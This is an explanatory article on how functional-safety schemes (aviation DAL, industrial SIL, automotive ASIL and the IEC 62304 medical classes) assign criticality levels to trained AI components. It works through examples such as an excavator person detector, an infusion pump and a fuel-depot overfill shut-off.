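# How AI components in safety-related systems are assigned criticality levels

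## Hazards, functions and the idea of a criticality level

A criticality level is a rating that engineers give to a system function, or to a component that performs it, according to the harm its failure could cause. The rating determines how much work the developer must do to justify confidence in that function or component. Most industries that build dangerous equipment have their own scheme. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), industrial plant uses safety integrity levels (SIL), carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and makers of medical software use the safety classes of the standard IEC 62304. Engineers devised these schemes for hardware and hand-written software, but now have to apply them to trained models, whose behaviour comes from data.

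Parts get separate ratings because careful checking is slow and expensive, and because many parts of a system could fail without hurting anyone. *Functional Safety and HMI*, an article by the software company KDAB, gives the example of a train, where a passenger lighting failure matters far less than a brake failure. Engineers therefore split up a system so that no component has a more demanding rating than it needs, and the effort saved can go to more critical components such as the brakes.

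For example, a camera on an excavator might feed a trained model that detects people in the image. In one installation, the model draws a box around each person on a monitor in the cab, and the driver has to react. In another, the same model sends a signal that stops the machine when somebody comes too close. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI people and object detection* describes a stereo camera, already on sale for construction and farm machinery, that offers both alerts and pre-programmed auto-stop commands. Machine-safety engineers usually call this automatic stop a protective stop, though in everyday speech it would be called an emergency stop. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the two separately.

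### From hazard to level

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment. Its definitions, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describe harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes hazards as conditions that can result in harm, which helps distinguish them from accidents. An excavator swinging towards a worker whom the driver cannot see is a hazard even if the worker steps back in time.

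The analysis starts with a list of hazards. Engineers usually draw it up in a group, using a set of prompt words for the ways a function can go wrong. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, includes the prompts "none", "too late" and "as well as". For the person detector, "none" means it misses a worker in plain view. "Too late" means it detects the worker after the bucket has already moved. "As well as" means it reports a person where there is only a barrel. On a monitor, that false detection only irritates the driver, but in the version that stops the machine it could bring a heavy load to a sudden halt, which may be a new hazard.

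The next step is to judge how severe each hazard could be. An excavator can crush a person, so this hazard has the highest severity. Industries differ in how much weight they also give to likelihood.

The engineers then trace the hazard to a function, which is something the system does for its user, as distinct from the component that does it. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazardous event arises, such as by stopping a machine before it reaches a person. A safety requirement differs from an ordinary statement of what the product is for. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do that and still cause a pile-up, so the matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres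 per second squared.

The function gets its rating at this point, ideally before anyone has chosen the technology. The IET advises specifying what the user needs, and how much the risk must be reduced, independently of how the developer will meet those requirements. A stop function should therefore get the same rating whether or not a neural network performs it.

The rating passes from the function to the components that carry it out. For the stop, these are the camera, the model, the code that compares distances, and the brake. Each component starts with the function's level, because a failure in any of them could prevent the stop. The IET describes a chain in which a machine-learning failure causes a software failure, which causes a system failure, which produces the hazard. An engineer who can keep one step from leading to the next has grounds for setting less demanding requirements for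 the model.

With a trained model, this step from function to component is the hardest. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues work through it for a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. They start with the requirement that the whole system make a forceful collision between arm and worker improbable. They split this into sub-goals, including a sufficiently low rate of missed people for the model within a stated set of operating conditions. They call the decomposition "non-trivial" and hold that nobody can derive definite performance requirements for the model at the outset. Their answer is to repeat the process several times, tightening the requirements as they learn where the model fails.

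The criticality level then determines how thoroughly people review the design, how they test it, who checks the testers, and what records they must keep.

### One model, two ratings

Applying this chain to the excavator camera twice gives different results, although the worst outcome is a crushed worker both times. DGUV Test is the testing arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Its *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) sorts assistance systems into five classes, and a person detector could fall into several of them. The ratings in the table are SIL and performance levels (PL), the scale used in the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1.

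| Class | What the system does | Person-detection version | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the driver | Camera picture on a monitor | Automatic self-checks that report failures; no PL or SIL |
| B | Warns the driver | Alarm when someone is near | As for A |
| C | Acts on the machine, but the safety plan does not count on it; the driver can override | Brakes to a standstill | As for A, with regard to functional-safety standards; no PL or SIL |
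| D | Acts on the machine, and the safety plan counts on it; the driver can override | The same braking | Everything the functional-safety standards require |
| E | Runs fully automatically, with no override | Driverless operation | Outside these test principles |

The display aid belongs in Class A or B. If the model misses someone, the driver can still look around, check the mirrors and follow the site rules, and DGUV Test assumes that full responsibility lies with the user. The model therefore needs no integrity level. If the same model controls a stop that the manufacturer relies on, it falls in Class D and needs an integrity level.

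C and D can have the same camera, model and brake. They differ in whether the manufacturer counts the braking among the measures that reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If it does, other protection may be thinner, and failing to detect a person is more likely to lead to an injury. The rating therefore depends on reliance on the braking as well as the power to stop the machine. Reliance is also harder to inspect than wiring. A driver who has watched the machine brake correctly for six months may stop checking the mirrors, whatever the manual says about responsibility.

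### Random and systematic failure

The ILO Encyclopaedia describes random hardware failures as physical faults, from wear and tear for example, that occur randomly in time. A relay can stick after working for ten years. Nobody can predict which relay will fail, but the failure rate over thousands of relays is steady enough to publish in a table. Adding a second relay to the circuit helps a good deal, because two rarely stick in the same hour.

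A systematic failure begins with a mistake. IEC 61508 defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. For example, if a programmer wrote the excavator's distance check in feet and the installer entered a limit of five, meaning metres, the machine would keep moving towards anyone between about one and a half and five metres away. This would happen every time. A second computer running the same program would fail at the same moment, and a new replacement would fail in the same way.

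Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Risktec's *An introduction to safety-critical software* says that hardwired safety systems fail mostly through age or wear, while software-based ones fail mostly through systematic errors. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, safety engineers shifted their attention toward systematic errors as software took over safety functions. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failure rates is technically infeasible, and that attempting it draws attention away from the design flaws that cause failures.

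Trained models belong with software here, though less obviously. A trained model normally gives the same answer to the same picture, and its errors come from how people built it. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. The report lists several causes of error in vision models: gaps in the training data, labelling errors, a bias towards common cases, and reliance on accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs depended on snow in the background. If nearly everyone in the training pictures stands upright, a model may miss a worker who crouches to tie a shoe, and it may well miss the same worker again in the next frame and the next day.

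A fair objection is that model errors look statistical, so the miss rate could be measured and treated like the relay's failure rate. The National Academies attribute the high error rates of learned components partly to their "inherently statistical nature".

Kurzidem and colleagues tried such a calculation. On a deliberately hard test set of 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people, their detector missed 1,897, or about one in four. Their target, performance level b, allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a person in *n* consecutive frames would be 0.25 to the power *n*. At nine frames this is about four in a million, which is below 10⁻⁵. The white paper states that this result requires statistically independent frames and no systematic errors. It then shows a person bending to tie a shoe and another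 half hidden behind a box. If the model consistently misses a posture, the chance of nine misses in a row is close to one.

The units also differ, since four in a million is a probability per run of nine frames and the limit is a rate per hour. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 4,000 such runs an hour. If somebody is always in view, the detector would miss about 0.016 runs an hour, more than a thousand times the limit. This comparison is rough too, because a missed run need not end in a collision, but the nine-frame result falls far short of showing that the detector meets its target. For unusual postures, the white paper relies on a conventional motion detector, which works however a person is standing.

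Learned components can still be given failure probabilities. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) observe in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that a mismatch between training data and operating data often triggers these components' failures. They monitor for the mismatch while the system runs and feed the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, so that the estimated failure probability changes with operating conditions. Unlike a relay's failure rate, which can come from a catalogue, a learned detector's depends on the site. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes, and represents the learned detector's malfunction as insufficient performance, separate from random hardware failure.

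### Assurance and measured reliability

Reliability can be measured as the number of failures in a given number of hours or trials. Assurance is the work and evidence that justify confidence that a component does what safety requires. This evidence includes test results, reviewed requirements, traceable design decisions, and records of where the training data came from.

The test in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) illustrates how much measurement alone can show. A person stands, and sometimes kneels, in at least 20 positions around a stationary machine, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, then in at least ten more with about a third of the body hidden. The system must give a warning every time and must never report a plain cylinder as a person. The test does not include heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke.

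That is a sensible test for a warning aid, but a weak measure of reliability. If a detector passed a hundred independent trials without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Demonstrating fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour by running time alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred machines could log those hours in about four months, but the result would hold only for sites like theirs, and strictly the count would start again whenever the maker retrained the model.

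Criticality levels offer a way around this problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures but limit software faults with non-statistical measures that depend on the integrity level. A higher level calls for more rigorous development because a more careful process is expected to leave fewer mistakes, though nobody can compute how many fewer. The IET calls the safety integrity level a matter of confidence that a function will work, and acknowledges that choosing the methods for each level takes engineering judgement.

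That judgement has considerable support for conventional software, where the Bureau of Indian Standards refers to a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures. It has much less support for trained models. The National Academies found in 2025 that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions about their training data that nobody can check before deployment, and that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. For example, a crouching worker is rare in most sets of photographs.

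Three questions about the ratings remain. The first is how each industry arrives at a level, and what a developer must do at that level when the component is a trained model. The second is where people have rated a component too low, and what happened. The third is whether the schemes can work for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which has no fixed function to rate and whose owners keep giving it new functions.

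## Levels set by the worst possible harm: aircraft and medical software

Engineers set the criticality level of aircraft and medical software by the worst consequence a failure could have, without estimating how likely the software is to contain the mistake that would cause that failure. Both schemes still use probability for other things, such as hardware wearing out, bad weather, or the chance that an overdose injures the patient.

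### Failure conditions in aircraft

Aircraft engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and its systems do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The results are called failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a failure condition by its effect on the aeroplane and on people, taking into account the phase of flight, operating conditions and outside events.

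Suppose a trained model finds the runway in a camera image and guides the aircraft to touchdown. If it cuts out at 1,000 metres on a clear day and an alert sounds, the pilots take over with a little extra work. If it cuts out just above the ground in fog, they must abandon the landing with very little time to react. If it places the runway fifty metres left of its true position, in fog and with no alert, the aircraft may come down on the grass and people may die. This one function therefore has three failure conditions of different severity, and the worst sets its level.

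The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives the probability it will tolerate for each. The last column lists the matching development assurance level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots; pilots too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
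| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much more work for the pilots; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | E |

The probabilities are averages over the operating life of every aircraft of the type. The FAA treats them as orders of magnitude, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition.

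The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is. The FAA counts several failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. A manufacturer would struggle to show this for two copies of the runway model trained on the same pictures.

### Where one in a billion comes from

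The figure of 10⁻⁹ was derived from a limit on serious accidents caused by all aircraft system failures together. The JAA, the body through which European regulators once coordinated their rules, explained the reasoning in its advisory material. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes had led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about 10 per cent of the total. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

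The JAA noted that nobody can check a total of this kind until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. The solution was to divide the total among the individual failure conditions in advance. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the usual assumption that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The 100 is a round number, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every individual target and still reach three times the total.

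Engineers can show by calculation that hardware meets 10⁻⁹. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in about one in ten billion one-hour flights. This calculation does not work for systematic failures, because both units share them, and testing is even less practical here than for the person detector. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about a thousand years without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by flying alone.

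For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Developers used to find design errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. In complex or highly integrated systems, this may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous the development assurance has to be.

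Airbus objected that a 2016 rule proposal treated the assignment of a level as a safety objective in its own right, which the company called "brand new". EASA, the European regulator, partially accepted the comment. It replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" is translated into a level of confidence in the development process, the DAL. Level A therefore replaces the 10⁻⁹ target, which no one can measure for software, but completing the Level A work does not show that the software meets that target.

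### Levels for functions and levels for items

Aviation uses two kinds of DAL. The functional development assurance level (FDAL) applies to a function, such as guiding the aircraft to touchdown. The item development assurance level (IDAL) applies to a piece of hardware or software that helps perform that function. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes an item as an element with bounded, well-defined interfaces.

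Engineers assign the FDAL and the IDAL at different stages of development. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), an industry recommended practice, covers the aircraft and its systems. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, which describes the previous revision, says the FDAL is chosen during the aircraft-level safety assessment, before anyone has designed the parts. Once the architecture exists, engineers assign an IDAL to each item and apply a more detailed standard to it, DO-178C for software or DO-254 for electronic hardware. In DO-178C, the older term "software level" means the same as IDAL, according to a passage quoted on the reference page *DAL A*.

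In the landing example, the function has FDAL A. If the camera model alone supplies the runway position, its software also has IDAL A. The item can sometimes have a lower level than the function if an independent part of the system would catch its errors. Having two levels separates mistakes in the requirements from mistakes in building the item. For example, a team could build the model exactly to a requirement that wrongly omits snow-covered runways. The FDAL governs how carefully people check the requirements for such mistakes.

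Patmos Engineering explains that software developers often create new requirements as they work, and must send these back to the system and safety engineers in case they affect safety. Unlike hand-written code, a trained model can pick up a behaviour from its data that no one wrote down, so developers may have nothing to send back until a test or an incident exposes it.

### Counting on the pilots

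The severity of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on that response after checks that the system indicates the failure, that the pilots will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists make this judgement, sometimes using simulator or flight tests.

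The guidance rules out assigning a probability to crew error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis assumes the pilots will take the required action. This assumption has a large effect on the level. For the same model, a loss of runway guidance might be major and call for Level C if an alert passes the three checks, but catastrophic and call for Level A without such an alert. Boeing's rating of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two 737 MAX crashes, depended on a similar assumption about pilots.

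### The medical decision tree

Medical software has a shorter procedure. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the standard IEC 62304, set out three safety classes. Its first version classified software mainly by possible injury, and let a hardware safeguard lower the class by one step. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) updated the classification "to include a risk-based approach", and the consolidated text presents it as a decision tree with three questions.

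1. Can a failure of the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard? If it cannot, the software is Class A.
2. With the safeguards outside the software in place, would the remaining risk be unacceptable? If it would not, the software is again Class A.
3. How bad could the resulting harm be? A non-serious injury gives Class B, and death or serious injury gives Class C.

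An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, is permanently disabling, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Class C applies until the manufacturer assigns a class.

Manufacturers answer the second question under a rule quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical-device makers: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." They therefore treat the failure as certain and consider only what happens afterwards. That still depends on chance, because an alarm may bring a nurse in time, or the patient may tolerate the wrong dose. Safeguards inside the same software do not count, because that software is assumed to have failed.

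The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the accompanying explanation, which restricts the rule to classification. A manufacturer that used the probability of 1 in the rest of its risk analysis would record every rare software fault as certain, and could no longer use the analysis to decide which faults to deal with first.

The consultancy also finds the wording of the second question almost absurd. Manufacturers are not supposed to sell devices whose risk is unacceptable, and if software failure could never lead to unacceptable risk, every product would be Class A. The question makes sense only for a hypothetical device whose external safeguards work but whose software has already failed.

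### One infusion pump, three possible classes

In a hypothetical case, a pump gives a hospital patient a strong opioid painkiller. A trained model uses the patient's breathing, pulse and pain scores to set the flow rate. The correct rate is 1 millilitre an hour, but the model sets it to 10.

With no external safeguard, the answer to the first question is yes, because the software can expose the patient to an overdose. For the second question, the manufacturer assumes that the model will make this error, however well it performed in trials. A tenfold opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing, so the risk is unacceptable. Because the patient could die, the software is Class C.

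Suppose the manufacturer now leaves the model unchanged but adds a flow restrictor, a narrow piece of tubing that passes no more than 2 millilitres an hour whatever the pump does. The clinicians on the project judge that this rate could make the patient drowsy and sick but is very unlikely to do worse. The answer to the first question is still yes. The answer to the second depends on whether they consider the remaining risk acceptable. If they do, the restrictor changes the class for this hazard to A, and if they don't, it changes it to B.

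The model could also set the flow to zero, which the restrictor can't prevent, and the patient would be in pain until somebody noticed. If the manufacturer considers that risk unacceptable, the software is Class B, because the worst remaining hazardous situation determines the class. With noradrenaline, which maintains blood pressure in patients in shock, an unnoticed stop could kill within minutes, so the software would be Class C again. A manufacturer selling one pump for many drugs has to classify its software for the most dangerous of them.

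### Two levels instead of three

IEC is preparing a second edition of IEC 62304 that would replace the three classes with two software process rigour levels. According to *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), a summary by the testing and certification organisation NSF, Level I essentially replaces Class A, and Level II replaces Classes B and C. NSF says the changes are meant to simplify classification and make the standard consistent with IEC 81001-5-1, the security standard for health software. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, adds that merging B and C removes the grey area between serious and non-serious injury.

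An earlier attempt was withdrawn around the end of 2021. IEC's *Health software* (2021), a draft for voting from that attempt, already used the term "software process rigor level". According to its cover note, the previous version had passed at IEC but not at ISO or CENELEC, the European electrical standards body. The current attempt produced a committee draft in 2025, which drew about 1,500 comments.

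The second edition of IEC 62304 looks unlikely to be published before 2028. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group was about to issue a second committee draft, with the final draft not due before 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. IntuitionLabs' guide, updated in October 2026, also treats the revision as a committee draft. IEC's own forecast was October 2028, and in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a webinar recap, Christian Kaestner, a member of the authoring team, could only say that he hoped for 2028. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a supplier's blog post, gives earlier dates that look wrong, with the final draft stage starting on 22 May 2026 and publication following as early as late 2026. For now manufacturers still have to use Classes A, B and C.

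The test for the lower level has changed during drafting. IntuitionLabs reports that IEC's design specification reserved Level I for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, and put any software that implements a risk control in Level II. Kaestner and Furlong, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, describe a looser test, under which software could qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. They warn that the wording may change. Safeguards outside the software would still count when assigning the level.

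The probability rule would change too. Kaestner and Furlong distinguish a defect, which is a mistake in the software, from a failure, which occurs when the mistake takes effect. Manufacturers would still assume that defects are certain, but could assume a lower probability of failure if they can justify it. In the slides, the probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that a defect causes a failure and P2 can be read as the chance that the failure then leads to harm. If one gross overdose in ten would seriously injure the patient, P2 is 0.1. Under the present rule, P1 is 1, so the probability of harm is also 0.1. A manufacturer that could justify a P1 of one in 10,000 would reduce the probability of harm to one in 100,000, and might then argue that harm is very unlikely. A manufacturer that cannot quantify P1 has to use the highest probability.

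This matters more for trained models than for most software. Programmers seldom have a failure rate for hand-written code, so they would usually have to use the highest value. The developer of a dosing model has test results and might use a rate such as one gross error in 10,000 patient records as P1, but that rate would hold only for patients who resemble those in the records. The drafters are still putting much of their effort into the annex that is to explain "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm". That annex will largely determine whether good test scores can lower a model's level.

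The merger of classes B and C into Level II has met resistance. The Johner Institute reports discussion in Germany of letting manufacturers restore the distinction within Level II through their own software development plans. Such a plan would comply with the new edition while leaving the old process almost unchanged, which suggests that some manufacturers find the distinction worth keeping. Without it, software that could at worst cause a brief injury would share a level with software that could kill. Kaestner and Furlong also expect stricter requirements at both levels, including architectural requirements even for Level I.

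BSI's *Medical device software*, the British project page, includes health software with machine learning in the draft's scope but excludes data quality and the validation of emergent behaviour. IntuitionLabs, relying on a July 2026 account by the German standards body VDE, says that the AI material is now in an annex with no mandatory requirements. The infusion model would therefore get a level under this standard, but its developers would need other guidance on how to check the training data.

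### Why leave probability out?

The practical reason for assuming the worst is that, until a product is in use, there is usually no reliable way to estimate how often the conditions that trigger a mistake will arise. The estimate would also come from the manufacturer, which saves money if it is low. Assuming the worst removes the temptation to underestimate, and it points the manufacturer towards safeguards an assessor can examine, such as a flow restrictor.

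The assumption that software will fail is also closer to the truth for trained models than for well-tested conventional code, where a programmer may reasonably object to it. A perception or dosing model normally makes errors, and its developers know roughly how many. The person detector that Fraunhofer researchers tested on hard images missed about one person in four. For a model that errs this often, a failure probability of 1 is a fair estimate over a few days of use.

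The rule is awkward for a component that is rarely used but could kill. Suppose the infusion model has a setting for newborn babies, which a general hospital uses twice a year. A gross error there could be fatal, so the software is Class C, just as it would be if every patient depended on that setting. If the setting produces a gross error once in a thousand uses, a single hospital would see one about every 500 years, but 5,000 hospitals with the pump would see about ten a year between them. Rarity at one hospital is therefore poor evidence that a mass-produced model is safe enough for a lower class, especially since developers have the least training data for rare cases.

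The FAA will not normally accept that a catastrophe arising from a single failure is extremely improbable, but it makes an exception where the conditions needed to turn the failure into a catastrophe are themselves extremely remote. The manufacturer has to show that the weather or the flight situation is rare, and asserting that the software is good does not count. The newborn setting would hardly qualify, since hospitals use it every year.

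The class is based on what happens if the software fails, not on what people would do without it. The work Class C requires for a seldom-used setting may cost more than the setting earns, so the manufacturer may drop the setting. Nurses would then calculate newborn doses by hand and may make more mistakes than the model would have.

Severity ratings also undervalue small harms that happen often. Suppose the same model gives one adult in twenty too little painkiller. Across a million patients, 50,000 people would be in avoidable pain. Yet this fault on its own would put the software in Class B at most, a lower class than the newborn setting, which has ten errors a year. Under the draft second edition, both would probably fall in Level II, unless the manufacturer could persuade an assessor that an hour of pain is negligible harm.

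## Levels set by the risk left to remove: industrial plant and cars

In industrial plant, engineers rate a safety function by how much risk is left for it to remove. They estimate how often an accident would happen with the existing protection and compare that with the frequency the company will tolerate. The function has to reduce the first frequency to the second. This requires figures for how often things go wrong, which the aviation and medical schemes avoid using for software. Carmakers assume the malfunction will happen, but they consider how often a car is in a situation where it could cause harm and how many people could still avoid that harm.

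### What a SIL measures

The safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that quantitative methods determine the SIL from a target probability of failure, which reflects the gap between the estimated and the tolerable risk. If analysts underestimate the gap, people are less safe than they should be, and if they overestimate it, the company pays for better hardware and stricter maintenance than it needs.

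IEC 61508 has two scales, one for safety functions needed no more than once a year and one for those needed more often. A plant may need a shut-off valve only once in five years, so engineers estimate how likely the valve is to fail when it is needed. A robot's person detector works all day, so they estimate its dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (needed once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or all the time) |
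|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL belongs to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or brake. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which reproduces the scope of the draft third edition, states that the standard can apply to part of a function but "does not provide a final SIL statement" for that part. Strictly speaking, then, a neural network that forms only part of a safety function cannot be rated SIL 3 on its own.

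### A petrol tank worked through

The process industry often uses layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to find the target. British fuel depots adopted it after December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes the steps. Analysts estimate how often each cause of the accident arises, multiply that frequency by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the target frequency.

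At a hypothetical depot, something that could overfill a tank happens 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The company assumes an operator will stop nine in ten of these events, which leaves 0.02 overfills a year, but it tolerates only 10⁻⁵ a year. A new automatic shut-off may therefore fail in at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, or one in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If the company doesn't count on the operator, the limit is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, which is SIL 4.

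Operators may not catch nine errors in ten, and the credit for their response also disappears if their alarm depends on the equipment whose failure started the event. If a level gauge sticks, for example, an alarm from the same gauge stays silent. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) points out that analysts cannot claim credit for the alarm in such a case, so this shut-off would need SIL 4. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports a similar dependence in a unit that recovers petrol vapour. The overfill protection failed along with the control system it should have been independent of, and petrol escaped.

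The required level also depends on the number of causes. Chambers says that a study typically has three to five credible ones, yet some analysts assess only one, or assess each separately and design for the worst. One of his examples is connecting the ship to the wrong tank. If staff do this once in 200 fills, and there are 50 fills a year, it happens 0.25 times a year, which alone would require SIL 3 at the hypothetical depot. Five causes of the same frequency would add up to 1.25 events a year and lower the limit to 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4.

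A trained model can change this calculation without being part of the safety function. The IET warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on a safety-related system. If a model controlled the filling at the depot and dangerous events rose from 0.2 to 2 a year, the shut-off would need SIL 4 even after credit is taken for the operator's risk reduction.

If the model is inside the function, reading the liquid level from a thermal camera and closing the valve, the camera, model and valve must share the allowance of one failure in 2,000 demands. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose reserving part of a function's allowance for random failures for the model's statistical errors. If the model got half, it could miss one overfill in 4,000. Showing this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 12,000 independent trials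 without a miss, in conditions like those at the depot.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Jahanian is mainly concerned with functions that limit harm after an accident has begun. These functions often share equipment. In a road tunnel fire, they are fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation. Suppose one trained model detects the fire for all three and misses one fire in 100. An analyst who gives each function a failure probability of 0.01 and multiplies them gets one in a million, but all three would fail together in about one fire in 100. Jahanian's method avoids this error by analysing every combination of working and failed subsystems. The tunnel in the case study has ten subsystems, so there are 1,024 combinations.

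### Risk graphs

Analysts can use a risk graph to set a SIL without failure frequencies. As Jahanian describes it, they choose a category for each of four factors: the consequence of the hazardous event, how often and how long people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how probable the unwanted event is. They then read the SIL from a preset chart. For a robot arm, a worker who stands beside it all shift would count as more exposed than a technician who visits once a month, and a slow arm would be easier to dodge than a fast one.

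This is quicker than LOPA, and it suits a new machine with no failure data. But the tolerable risk is built into the chart, where it is easy to overlook. A company that copies a chart from another industry also adopts that industry's view of how many deaths are tolerable.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is close to replacing the current edition of the standard, from 2010. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026, but it gives no result and still describes the document as in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps to revise the standards, gives early 2027 as the expected date. Part 5 contains the example methods for setting a SIL, and the only changes to it listed in Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* are updated references and alignment with the other parts.

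The position on AI changes more. Braband and Schäbe quote the second edition as marking AI for fault correction "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The draft scope on BSI's page divides AI software into classes and applies the standard to Class I, and to Class II with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the scope mentions only the hardware that runs it. The companion specification is also late. *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that the part with worked examples is still a draft after comments closed in April 2026.

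### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They rate hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. For example, a trained model that finds lane markings for a steering assistant might mistake a repaired crack on a country road for a lane line, causing the assistant to steer towards oncoming traffic.

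The analysts give this event a class each for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The definitions below follow the 2011 edition, as summarised in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
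| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

The standard prints a table of all the combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the same results. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives no ASIL, and neither does a class of 0 for any of the three, such as S0 for no injuries. Addition works because one class up means, very roughly, ten times the risk, so adding classes is like multiplying probabilities. For example, up to one person in a hundred fails to avoid the harm at C1, and up to one in ten at C2.

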